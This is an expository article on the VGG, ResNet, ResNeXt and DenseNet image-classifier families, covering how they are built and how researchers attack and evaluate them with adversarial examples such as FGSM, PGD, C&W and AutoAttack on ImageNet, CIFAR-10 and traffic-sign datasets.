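# VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet as targets of adversarial attack in object and traffic-sign recognition

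## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and victim models

VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet are four families of convolutional neural networks, programs that assign a picture a label such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Their designers published them between 2014 and 2017, and they differ mainly in how their layers connect. They are now standard targets in the study of adversarial attack, in which someone slightly alters a picture to make the network mislabel it. Some networks resist these attacks better than others, but it is harder to tell whether the layout of their layers is the reason, because the outcome also depends on the training method, the data and the attack.

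### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across that grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three pixels high and three wide. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, with large values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A layer with 64 filters therefore produces 64 channels. The layer needs few weights because it uses the same filter at every position. A 5×5 filter over a single channel has 25 weights, while one unit connected to every pixel of a 100×100 greyscale image has 10,000.

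Between convolutions, the network usually sets negative values to zero, and occasional pooling layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a small network with two convolutional layers of 64 filters, a pooling layer, two convolutional layers of 128 filters, another pooling layer, and two layers of 256 units in which every unit connects to every value in the previous layer. The network then produces ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the label is the class with the largest number.

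Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the right class. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change if each weight moved slightly. For each of many thousands of batches of images, the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most attacks instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

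Vision transformers are now used alongside convolutional networks. They cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Their layers then update each patch's numbers using information from all the other patches, with weights that the network computes for each image.

### The pictures

Two general image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, recur in this literature. ImageNet is a large set of photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each image is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. Early experiments also used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 classifiers on ImageNet, partly because the networks had been designed for it and partly because earlier work had found its images easier to attack and harder to defend than those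 of MNIST and CIFAR.

The usual datasets for road signs are GTSRB, with more than 50,000 images of German signs in 43 classes, and LISA, with about 6,000 annotated images of American signs. LISA has 47 classes, but attack studies usually keep a subset of the more common ones, typically 16. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides sign recognition into detection, which finds the sign in the camera frame, and classification, which identifies the cropped sign. GTSRB supports only classification, so an attack that makes a classifier label a cropped stop sign as a speed limit does not show whether a detector would have found the sign or what a car would do next.

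### Adversarial examples and the budget

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that, for every network and image tested, a change that was hard to see could make the network misclassify the image. Networks still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them barely readable, but classified none correctly after much fainter adversarial changes.

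Most later work turns the problem around and fixes the size of the change in advance. An adversarial example is then any x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true label and ε the perturbation budget. That is an untargeted attack. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The budget, the attacker's aim and the attacker's knowledge together make up the threat model. In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's weights and gradients; in a black-box attack the attacker does not, and may see only the network's answers.

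Carlini and Wagner set out the three usual measures of the size of δ. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The most common choice is L∞. The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The budget is meant to be small enough that no change within it alters what the picture shows. A sticker on a stop sign does not fit an L∞ budget because it changes a few pixels by a large amount, so attacks of that kind limit the changed area instead.

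Why should so small a change matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has n inputs and weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the score by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, that comes to

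(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If the score is a logit, a shift of 0.96 multiplies the odds of that class by about 2.6. The effects would mostly cancel if the direction of each change were random, typically leaving a total shift of about 0.017. The images would look equally noisy in both cases. The attacker makes thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way, and the advantage over random changes grows with the number of inputs.

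Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the argument applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one, and concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the target class's logit along the straight line from image to adversarial example and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight.

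### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues drew from their linear argument, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights. It is cheap and rather weak. In the tests by Su and colleagues, targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting.

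Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters an image in many small steps, often starting from a random point near the original. After any step that exceeds the perturbation budget, it brings the image back within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but PGD was later found to miss some adversarial examples.

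The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, goes back to looking for the smallest change that works. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is here a penalty that stays positive until the target class has the highest logit, and a search finds a suitable value for the constant c. The attack made its name against defensive distillation, a training method whose first tests had cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image. A further setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the wrong answer wins by a margin, which tends to help when the example has to fool some other network as well.

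AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a method that minimises the change to the image, and a black-box method that uses random search instead of gradients. It succeeds on an image if any of the four fools the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on 49 published defences with deterministic outputs. In 13 cases, accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points lower than the defence's own paper had reported. One network kept 89.48% accuracy against the first version of PGD but 0% against the second. The first version is designed to increase the ordinary loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is almost certain of its answer, leaving PGD without a direction in which to change the image. The second avoids this by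 using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

Vanishing gradients matter a good deal when comparing architectures, because a network that has them will look robust under a weak attack, and readers cannot tell why from its accuracy alone.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at 8/255, because it changes images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This objection is fair for deployed systems that screen inputs with a detector, but weaker when the attacker knows about the detector. Su and colleagues note that the C&W attack has got past ten detection methods. Realism also matters less for ranking networks than giving them all the same hard test.

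### Training against the attack

Standard training minimises the loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker could make. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training, so in practice the program attacks each batch of images with PGD and then updates the weights on the results.

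Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, which cut their network's error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way resisted FGSM but not PGD. Training with PGD worked better but lowered accuracy on clean images. Their widened ResNet scored 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training and 87.3% after PGD training, and the PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered, because PGD training could make their smallest networks predict one class for every image, although standard training worked on them. Architecture and training method are therefore hard to study separately, because the benefit of an architecture may depend on how the network was trained.

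### Source and victim

An attacker can fool a network without having access to it. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others with different layers or different training data. Between two of their small digit classifiers, such examples caused an error rate of 20.3% in one direction and 6.6% in the other. The source model is the network on which the attacker computes the example, and the victim is the network the attacker wants to fool. A white-box attack uses one network as both. When the two differ, the attack succeeds only if the example transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim.

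The CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues show how much an attack's success depends on the source network, which is used to generate the adversarial examples. Each test used seven-step PGD against the same adversarially trained victim network, and every source network had the victim's architecture.

| Source model | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The victim itself | 50.0% |
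| A separate copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| A copy with standard training | 86.0% |

The attack has little effect with a standard source. The network might seem almost invulnerable from the last row alone, but wrong half the time from the second row alone. A report of how well a ResNet withstood an attack is therefore of little use unless it also names the source.

### What "robust" can mean

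Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim. Su and colleagues, like many others, count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under attack, including those it misclassifies without one. A network with 80% clean accuracy and a 75% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 20%. A network with higher clean accuracy can therefore have higher robust accuracy than another, even when attacks succeed equally often on both.

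In principle, robust accuracy covers every possible change within the budget, but nobody can check them all. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard (in practice, out of reach) even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out every successful attack within the budget, gives a lower bound. The two bounds can be far apart, but they were close for one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, which had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack. For larger images and networks, the proofs have usually given much looser bounds.

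Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance on images damaged by chance, whereas adversarial robustness is its performance in the worst case an attacker can create. To measure the former, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. Newer designs had lower average error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and VGG-19 scored 88.9, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. But ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on clean images, and when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much each network got worse, they found negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet. These results don't show how well either ResNet-50 or VGG-19 would withstand PGD.

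### Why the same networks keep returning

VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet are common targets largely because they are convenient. Anyone can download trained weights for them, which saves researchers from training the networks themselves and gives a white-box attacker everything the attack needs. Their accuracy on clean images is also on record, so a researcher can check that a copy works properly before attacking it. Results for a new attack are easier to compare with earlier ones when the attacks target the same networks.

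The families are also useful to compare. Su and colleagues list VGG-19 as having 144 million parameters and classifying 71.1% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess. A 152-layer ResNet reaches 77.8% with 60.6 million parameters, and a 161-layer DenseNet reaches 77.6% with 29 million. The ResNet and DenseNet are almost equally accurate but very different internally, so comparing them is about as close to a controlled comparison as ready-made networks allow. It is still not very close, because their training may also have differed.

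Croce and colleagues warn that for years researchers tested new L∞ attacks on the same couple of public defended models per dataset, and that some attacks may have overfitted to those models. In response, they assembled a public collection of more than 80 robust models.

Of the 19 traffic-sign attack studies that Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate, only three include a VGG, ResNet or DenseNet among the networks attacked. Many of the others use LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN or close variants of them. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues released these two small sign classifiers with the code for their 2017 sticker attack.

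## How VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet are built

The four families were designed to classify ordinary photographs more accurately, and their designers did not test them against attacks. The layout of their connections still matters to an attacker, because it affects how a small change to the pixels spreads towards the label, and most attacks use a gradient computed back through the same connections.

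All four teams tested their designs on ImageNet, three of them through its annual competition, ILSVRC. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's most probable class is wrong. Top-5 error, the competition's main measure, is the share for which the right class is not among the five most probable. Errors from different papers often can't be compared directly, because testers may use a single crop from the centre of each photograph, average the network's predictions over ten crops, or average them over several image sizes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, reported top-1 errors for their 50-layer network of 22.85% with ten crops and 20.74% with several sizes.

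### VGG

VGG is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested whether extra layers alone would make a classifier more accurate. They increased the depth from 11 layers to 19, counting only those with weights, and kept the rest of the design fixed.

Small filters made VGG's depth feasible. Leading networks of the previous two years had begun with filters 7 or 11 pixels wide, whereas nearly every convolution in VGG is 3×3. Two such layers in a row cover the same area as one 5×5 layer. Each value in the second layer's output depends on a 3×3 square of first-layer values, and each of those depends on a 3×3 square of the first layer's input. These nine input squares overlap, each shifted by one position from the next, so together they span 5×5 positions. A third layer extends the span to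 7×7.

The stack also needs fewer weights. Suppose every layer receives C channels and produces C channels. A 3×3 filter has 9 weights for each input channel, or 9C, and the layer has C filters, which makes 9C² weights. The comparison is then

two 3×3 layers: 2 × 9C² = 18C²

one 5×5 layer: 25C².

Two stacked 3×3 layers with 256 channels have about 1.18 million weights, while one 5×5 layer has about 1.64 million. With C channels, three 3×3 layers have 27C² weights and one 7×7 layer has 49C². VGG also applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after each convolution. This lets two stacked 3×3 convolutions compute functions that no single convolution can. Without the ReLU between them, they would amount to a single 5×5 convolution with restricted weights. Simonyan and Zisserman tested the benefit of stacking by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer.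 The shallower network's top-1 error was 7% higher.

VGG-16, the 16-layer version, has 13 convolutional layers in five groups. The groups produce 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, and a pooling layer after each group halves the width and height of the feature maps. For an image 224 pixels wide, the width therefore shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. Three fully connected layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units.

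Most of the network's parameters sit at the point where the convolutions end. The last pooling layer leaves 512 channels of 7×7 values, or 25,088 numbers. Each of the 4,096 units in the next layer has a separate weight for every one of them:

7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096 = 102,760,448.

The layer sizes give the following totals for VGG-16.

| Part of VGG-16 | Weights |
|---|---|
| 13 convolutional layers | 14.7 million |
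| First fully connected layer | 102.8 million |
| Second fully connected layer | 16.8 million |
| Third fully connected layer | 4.1 million |
| Total | 138.3 million |

VGG's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it does per image. The fully connected layers hold 89% of the weights but account for less than 1% of the arithmetic, because the network uses each of those weights only once per image. He and colleagues count 15.3 billion multiply-and-add steps for the whole network.

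Adding layers to VGG reduced its error up to a point. With a single image size for training and testing, top-1 error fell from 29.6% with 11 layers to 28.7% with 13 and 27.0% with 16, but was 27.3% with 19. Training on images of varied sizes lowered the error of the 16- and 19-layer networks to 25.6% and 25.5%. Simonyan and Zisserman also built another 16-layer network in which three of the convolutions were 1×1, so they combined channels without using neighbouring positions. Its error was 28.1%, higher than that of the 16-layer network with 3×3 filters throughout, so covering neighbouring positions mattered as well as the number of layers.

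At ILSVRC 2014, the VGG team came second in classification by combining seven networks, with a top-5 error of 7.3%. The winner, Google's GoogLeNet, scored 6.7%. VGG won the localisation task, in which a network must also draw a box around the object. Simonyan and Zisserman then released the weights of the 16- and 19-layer networks.

To train the deeper versions of VGG, Simonyan and Zisserman first trained the 11-layer network from random weights, then copied some of its layers into the larger networks as a starting point. They later found that a better way of choosing the random weights made this unnecessary, but networks much deeper than 19 layers needed more than good initial weights.

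### The degradation problem

In principle, extra layers should never make a network fit its training images worse. Someone could take a trained 18-layer network and insert 16 layers that pass on their input unchanged. The resulting 34-layer network would give the same outputs, so the best 34-layer network must fit the training images at least as well.

He and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution. They built "plain" networks on VGG's pattern, with 3×3 filters and twice as many channels whenever the grid halves, but with far fewer channels overall. Their 34-layer plain network needs only 18% of the arithmetic of VGG-19. They then made a second copy of each network, adding skip connections but no parameters. These are the top-1 errors on ImageNet with ten crops:

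| Depth | Plain network | Same network with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without skip connections, the deeper network performed worse than the shallower one. Its error on the training images was also higher throughout training, which rules out overfitting, since an overfitted network does well on images it has seen. Kaiming He and colleagues named this effect degradation. It also occurred on CIFAR-10, where a 56-layer plain network did worse than a 20-layer one and a 110-layer plain network had an error above 60%.

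Vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades on its way back through many layers, seemed an unlikely cause to He and colleagues. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard average and spread across a batch of images, and the gradients they measured had a healthy size. Training three times as long did not fix the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks improve exponentially slowly, but left the cause open.

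At 18 layers, skip connections made almost no difference to the final error, though the network reached it faster. They clearly reduced the error only once the plain network had become hard to train. So the original paper's case for skip connections is that they make deep networks trainable, which is no direct reason to expect them to make a network easier or harder to fool.

### Residual blocks

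A ResNet consists mainly of residual blocks. Each block adds its input x to the output of a small stack of layers f:

y = ReLU(x + f(x)).

In the basic block, f is a 3×3 convolution, a ReLU and another 3×3 convolution, with batch normalisation after each convolution. The skip connection that carries x has no weights.

Because the block adds x to the output of its layers, the layers only have to learn the change to x. If a value enters the block as 5.0 and should ideally leave as 5.2, plain layers must produce 5.2, but the layers in a residual block need only produce 0.2. To leave the input unchanged, they need only produce zero, which training can approach by shrinking the weights. He and colleagues expected most useful blocks to make small corrections. They supported this by measuring the outputs of the 3×3 layers, which were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller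 still in deeper ResNets.

The addition works only if x and f(x) have the same shape, but at three points in an ImageNet ResNet the grid's height and width halve while the number of channels doubles. Kaiming He and colleagues tried filling the missing channels with zeros or using a 1×1 convolution on the skip connection to produce the right number of channels. A 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.03% with the zeros and 24.52% with the convolutions. Putting a convolution on every skip connection reduced the error to 24.19%, a gain they judged too small to justify the extra weights. Their larger networks use the convolution only where the shape changes.

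For networks of 50 layers or more, they replaced the basic block with the bottleneck block. A 1×1 convolution first reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores the 256. The number of weights is

(256 × 64) + (3 × 3 × 64 × 64) + (64 × 256) = 69,632.

A basic block with 256 channels throughout would have 1,179,648 weights, about 17 times as many as the bottleneck. The bottleneck has slightly fewer weights than a basic block with 64 channels, which has 73,728.

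ResNet-50 has one 7×7 convolution at the start, 16 bottleneck blocks of three layers each, and one fully connected layer at the end, for a total of 50 layers. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have 33 and 50 bottleneck blocks, while ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have 8 and 16 basic blocks. Before the final layer, all of them average each channel over its 7×7 grid. In ResNet-50, the final layer maps the resulting 2,048 averages to 1,000 classes, which takes about 2 million weights, compared with 124 million in VGG's three fully connected layers.

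*Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) lists 11.7 million parameters for ResNet-18, 21.8 million for ResNet-34, 25.6 million for ResNet-50, 44.5 million for ResNet-101 and 60.2 million for ResNet-152. Su and colleagues report 60.6 million for ResNet-152. ResNet-152 has about nine times as many layers as VGG-16 but fewer than half the parameters.

In ten-crop testing, ResNet's top-1 error fell from 22.85% with 50 layers to 21.75% with 101 and 21.43% with 152. An ensemble of six ResNets won ILSVRC 2015 with a top-5 error of 3.57%. In Faster R-CNN, an object detector, He and colleagues replaced the VGG-16 backbone with ResNet-101 and changed nothing else. Average precision on COCO, a standard set of images for testing detectors, rose from 21.2% to 27.2%.

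Attack studies on ResNet are hard to compare without knowing which version the researchers used, because the CIFAR-10 versions are much smaller than the ImageNet ones. In the original basic-block design, the CIFAR-10 versions start with 16 channels instead of 64 and never exceed 64. ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 has 0.85 million parameters, about a thirtieth of ResNet-50's count. Adding layers did not always reduce error on CIFAR-10. A 110-layer network reached 6.43% error, while a 1,202-layer one reached 7.93% despite fitting the training images almost perfectly. He and colleagues attributed the worse result to overfitting.

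### Pre-activation

The original residual block ends with a ReLU after the addition, so any negative value in the sum becomes zero before the next block receives it. The input is therefore slightly altered as it passes through, and this problem grows with depth.

The same four researchers removed this obstacle the following year. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalisation and the ReLU to the front of each convolution, inside f. This arrangement, called pre-activation, leaves nothing on the main path except additions:

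x₁ = x₀ + f₀(x₀), x₂ = x₁ + f₁(x₁), and so on.

Substituting each equation into the next gives, for any later block L,

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

Every block receives the original input plus the sum of all earlier corrections, whereas a plain network passes the input through a long chain of multiplications. The sum is exact only between blocks of the same shape, because skip connections that change the shape have their own weights. The sum also gives the gradient a direct path back through the network, which is important for attacks that transfer between models.

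He and colleagues tested how much a clean path matters by altering the skip connections. Their baseline was a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks and 6.61% error on CIFAR-10. When they halved the signal on every skip connection and left f unchanged, error stayed above 20%. Halving a signal 54 times divides it by about 18 quadrillion, which makes the large effect less surprising. Halving f(x) as well gave 12.35% error. Putting a 1×1 convolution on every skip connection gave 12.22%, even though the convolution could have learned to pass its input on unchanged. Since these altered networks also fitted the training images worse, He and colleagues concluded that the problem was in training them rather than in what they could represent.

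Pre-activation helped the deepest networks most. It cut CIFAR-10 error from 7.61% to 4.92% with 1,001 layers, but only from 5.93% to 5.46% with 164 layers. On ImageNet, it cut top-1 error from 21.8% to 20.7% with 200 layers and from 21.3% to 21.1% with 152 layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis saw no significant difference on ImageNet below 100 layers and went back to the original order for those networks. The choice therefore probably matters little to ResNet-50's clean accuracy.

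Part of the improvement seems to come instead from batch normalisation, which in the new order rescales the input to every convolution. In the original order, the block adds its normalised output to the skip connection's signal, and the next convolution receives the unnormalised sum. The 164-layer pre-activation network ended with slightly higher training loss than the original but made fewer errors on new images, which He and colleagues attribute to this difference in normalisation.

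### Wide residual networks

A ResNet with a thousand layers is slow to train because the layers must be computed one after another. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also suspected that many of the layers contribute little, since a skip connection lets the signal bypass a block and nothing forces the block to learn anything useful. They proposed using fewer blocks with more channels in each.

WRN-n-k means a wide residual network with n convolutional layers and k times the original number of channels. The CIFAR versions use pre-activation and basic blocks, in three groups with 16k, 32k and 64k channels. Because k multiplies both the input and output channels of a convolution, the number of weights grows with k². A 40-layer network has 0.6 million parameters with k = 1, 2.2 million with k = 2, 8.9 million with k = 4 and 35.7 million with k = 8. Its error on CIFAR-10 fell with each increase in k, from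 6.85% to 4.66%.

A wide ResNet had a lower error on CIFAR-10 than a much deeper one with a similar number of parameters. WRN-16-8, with 16 layers and 11.0 million parameters, had an error of 4.27%. The 1,001-layer pre-activation ResNet, with 10.2 million parameters, had an error of 4.92% with the same batch size and 4.62% with smaller batches. WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million parameters, reached 4.00%. The ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD also uses widened layers.

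Width substituted for depth less fully on ImageNet. Tripling the channels of ResNet-18 raised its parameter count to 101.8 million and lowered its top-1 error to 24.06%. ResNet-50 matched that error with a quarter as many parameters. Widening worked better with bottleneck blocks. WRN-50-2 doubles the channels of the 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50 and has 68.9 million parameters. Its error of 21.9% was slightly below ResNet-152's 22.16%, and it took about a fifth less time per batch.

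Depth is only a rough guide to a ResNet's size. WRN-28-10 has about a quarter as many layers as the 110-layer CIFAR ResNet but more than 20 times as many parameters. If one of them resists an attack better, we can't tell from their names alone whether depth, width or total size is the reason.

### ResNeXt

A residual network can be enlarged by making it deeper or wider. Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, added a third option, which is to increase the number of parallel paths inside each block. They called this number cardinality. They took the idea partly from GoogLeNet and its successors, the Inception networks, which send their input down several different paths and merge the results. Inception networks were accurate for the amount of arithmetic they needed, but their designers had chosen each path's filters by hand, which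 made the networks hard to adapt to new tasks. ResNeXt gives every path the same structure, so designers need to choose only the number of paths and their width.

A ResNeXt block with C paths computes

y = x + T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_C(x),

followed by a ReLU. Each T is a small bottleneck with its own weights. In the standard version, with 32 paths of width 4, every path reduces 256 channels to 4, applies a 3×3 convolution to those 4, and expands them back to 256. The widths keep the total cost close to that of ResNet's bottleneck.

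| Layer | ResNet block, 256-64-64-256 | ResNeXt block, 32 paths of width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First 1×1 | 256 × 64 = 16,384 | 32 × 256 × 4 = 32,768 |
| 3×3 | 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 | 32 × 9 × 4 × 4 = 4,608 |
| Last 1×1 | 64 × 256 = 16,384 | 32 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 |
| Total weights | 69,632 | 70,144 |

The ResNet and ResNeXt blocks differ by less than 1% in their total number of weights, but the weights are distributed differently. The 3×3 convolution, which combines values from neighbouring positions, has more than half of the weights in the ResNet block. In the ResNeXt block it has under 7%, although it handles 128 channels instead of 64.

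A ResNeXt block with 32 parallel paths is equivalent to a single path with a grouped convolution in the middle, so the paths don't have to be programmed separately. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and applies each filter only to the channels in its own group.

First, all 32 paths begin with a 1×1 convolution on the same 256 channels, each producing 4. Placing their filters side by side gives a single 1×1 convolution that produces 128 channels. Next, each path applies its 3×3 convolution to its own 4 channels and ignores the other 124, which is exactly what a grouped convolution with 32 groups does. Last, write bᵢ for the four numbers that path i has at some position, and Aᵢ for the weights that expand them to 256. Adding the paths gives

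A₁b₁ + A₂b₂ + … + A₃₂b₃₂ = [A₁ A₂ … A₃₂] · [b₁; b₂; …; b₃₂].

The right-hand side is one 1×1 convolution from 128 channels to 256. Xie and colleagues trained the block in three equivalent forms, got the same results, and kept the grouped form because it was the fastest. The construction needs at least three layers per path, because with two, as in ResNet's basic block, the paths merge into an ordinary wider block.

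Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of cardinality by varying the number of paths in a 50-layer network and narrowing the paths to keep computation about constant. They measured top-1 error on one crop per image.

| Paths | Width of each path | Weights per block | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ResNet-50) | 64 | 69,632 | 23.9% |
| 2 | 40 | 69,760 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 24 | 69,888 | 22.6% |
| 8 | 14 | 71,456 | 22.3% |
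| 32 | 4 | 70,144 | 22.2% |

Each increase in the number of paths reduced error, though eight paths gave nearly all the gain. With 101 layers, 32 paths reduced error by less, from 22.0% to 21.2%. Training error also fell, so the added paths seem to let the network represent more rather than only reducing overfitting.

Increasing cardinality also reduced error more than increasing depth or width. When Xie and colleagues roughly doubled the computation of ResNet-101, they got an error of 21.7% by going to 200 layers, 21.3% by widening the bottleneck and 20.4% by using 64 paths of width 4. However, with equal computation, their 101-layer ResNeXt took 0.95 seconds per training batch, compared with 0.70 for ResNet-101, because the software at the time handled grouped convolutions inefficiently.

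Removing the skip connections raised error from 23.9% to 31.2% in ResNet-50 and from 22.2% to 26.1% in ResNeXt-50. ResNeXt-50, which has 32 parallel paths where ResNet-50 has one, had lower error both with and without skip connections, so the two features help in at least partly different ways.

ResNeXt-50 has 25.0 million parameters, and the matching 101-layer version has about 44 million. A group of networks built on ResNeXt came second at ILSVRC 2016 with a top-5 error of 3.03%, behind the winner's 2.99%. Xie and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the VGG and ResNet designs had worked well on many tasks, not that they resist adversarial examples.

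### DenseNet

Each ResNet block computes f(x) from its input x and adds the two, so later layers receive only the sum and cannot in general recover its parts. In *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) argued that this addition may impede the flow of information. They also cited experiments in which researchers randomly dropped ResNet layers during training and still got good results, which suggested that many of the layers were redundant.

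DenseNet concatenates instead. A layer's output goes next to the earlier channels, which stay as they were. Adding 64 channels to another 64 gives 64 channels of sums, while concatenating them gives 128. Inside a dense block, each layer receives everything that came before it:

x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x₀, x₁, …, x_{ℓ−1}]),

where the square brackets stand for concatenation and H_ℓ for the operations in layer ℓ. A block of six layers therefore has 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 direct connections, counting those from the block's input, where a plain stack has six.

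Earlier channels remain available within a DenseNet block, so each layer needs to add only a few new ones. The number it adds is the growth rate, k. If k₀ channels enter the block, layer ℓ receives k₀ + k(ℓ − 1) channels. Huang and colleagues used growth rates as low as 12 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet, whereas VGG's later layers produce 512 channels each.

DenseNet limits the computation its growing input requires in two ways. The first is a bottleneck, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the accumulated channels to 4k, or 128 on ImageNet, before each 3×3 convolution. Batch normalisation and a ReLU come before each convolution, as in a pre-activation ResNet. The second is compression, in which a transition layer between dense blocks halves the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution and halves the grid's width and height with a pooling layer. Networks that use both are called DenseNet-BC,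 and all of Huang and colleagues' ImageNet models are of this kind.

In DenseNet-121, the first convolution produces 64 channels and a pooling layer reduces the grid to 56×56. With a growth rate of 32, the six layers of the first block add 6 × 32 = 192 channels, which brings the total to 256. The transition layer then halves that to 128. Later blocks add channels and later transition layers halve them in the same way.

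| Dense block | Grid | Channels entering | Layers × growth rate | Channels leaving | After the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56 | 64 | 6 × 32 = 192 | 256 | 128 |
| 2 | 28×28 | 128 | 12 × 32 = 384 | 512 | 256 |
| 3 | 14×14 | 256 | 24 × 32 = 768 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 4 | 7×7 | 512 | 16 × 32 = 512 | 1,024 | no transition |

The last layer of the fourth block receives 992 channels and adds 32, making 1,024. The network averages each channel over its grid and passes the results to a single fully connected layer. The 58 dense layers contain two convolutions each, or 116 in all. The first convolution, one convolution in each of the three transitions and the fully connected layer bring the total to 121.

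The network has about 7.9 million weights, or 8.0 million parameters including those of batch normalisation. That is less than a third of ResNet-50's count and about 6% of VGG-16's. About half of them are in the 1×1 convolutions that condense the accumulated channels.

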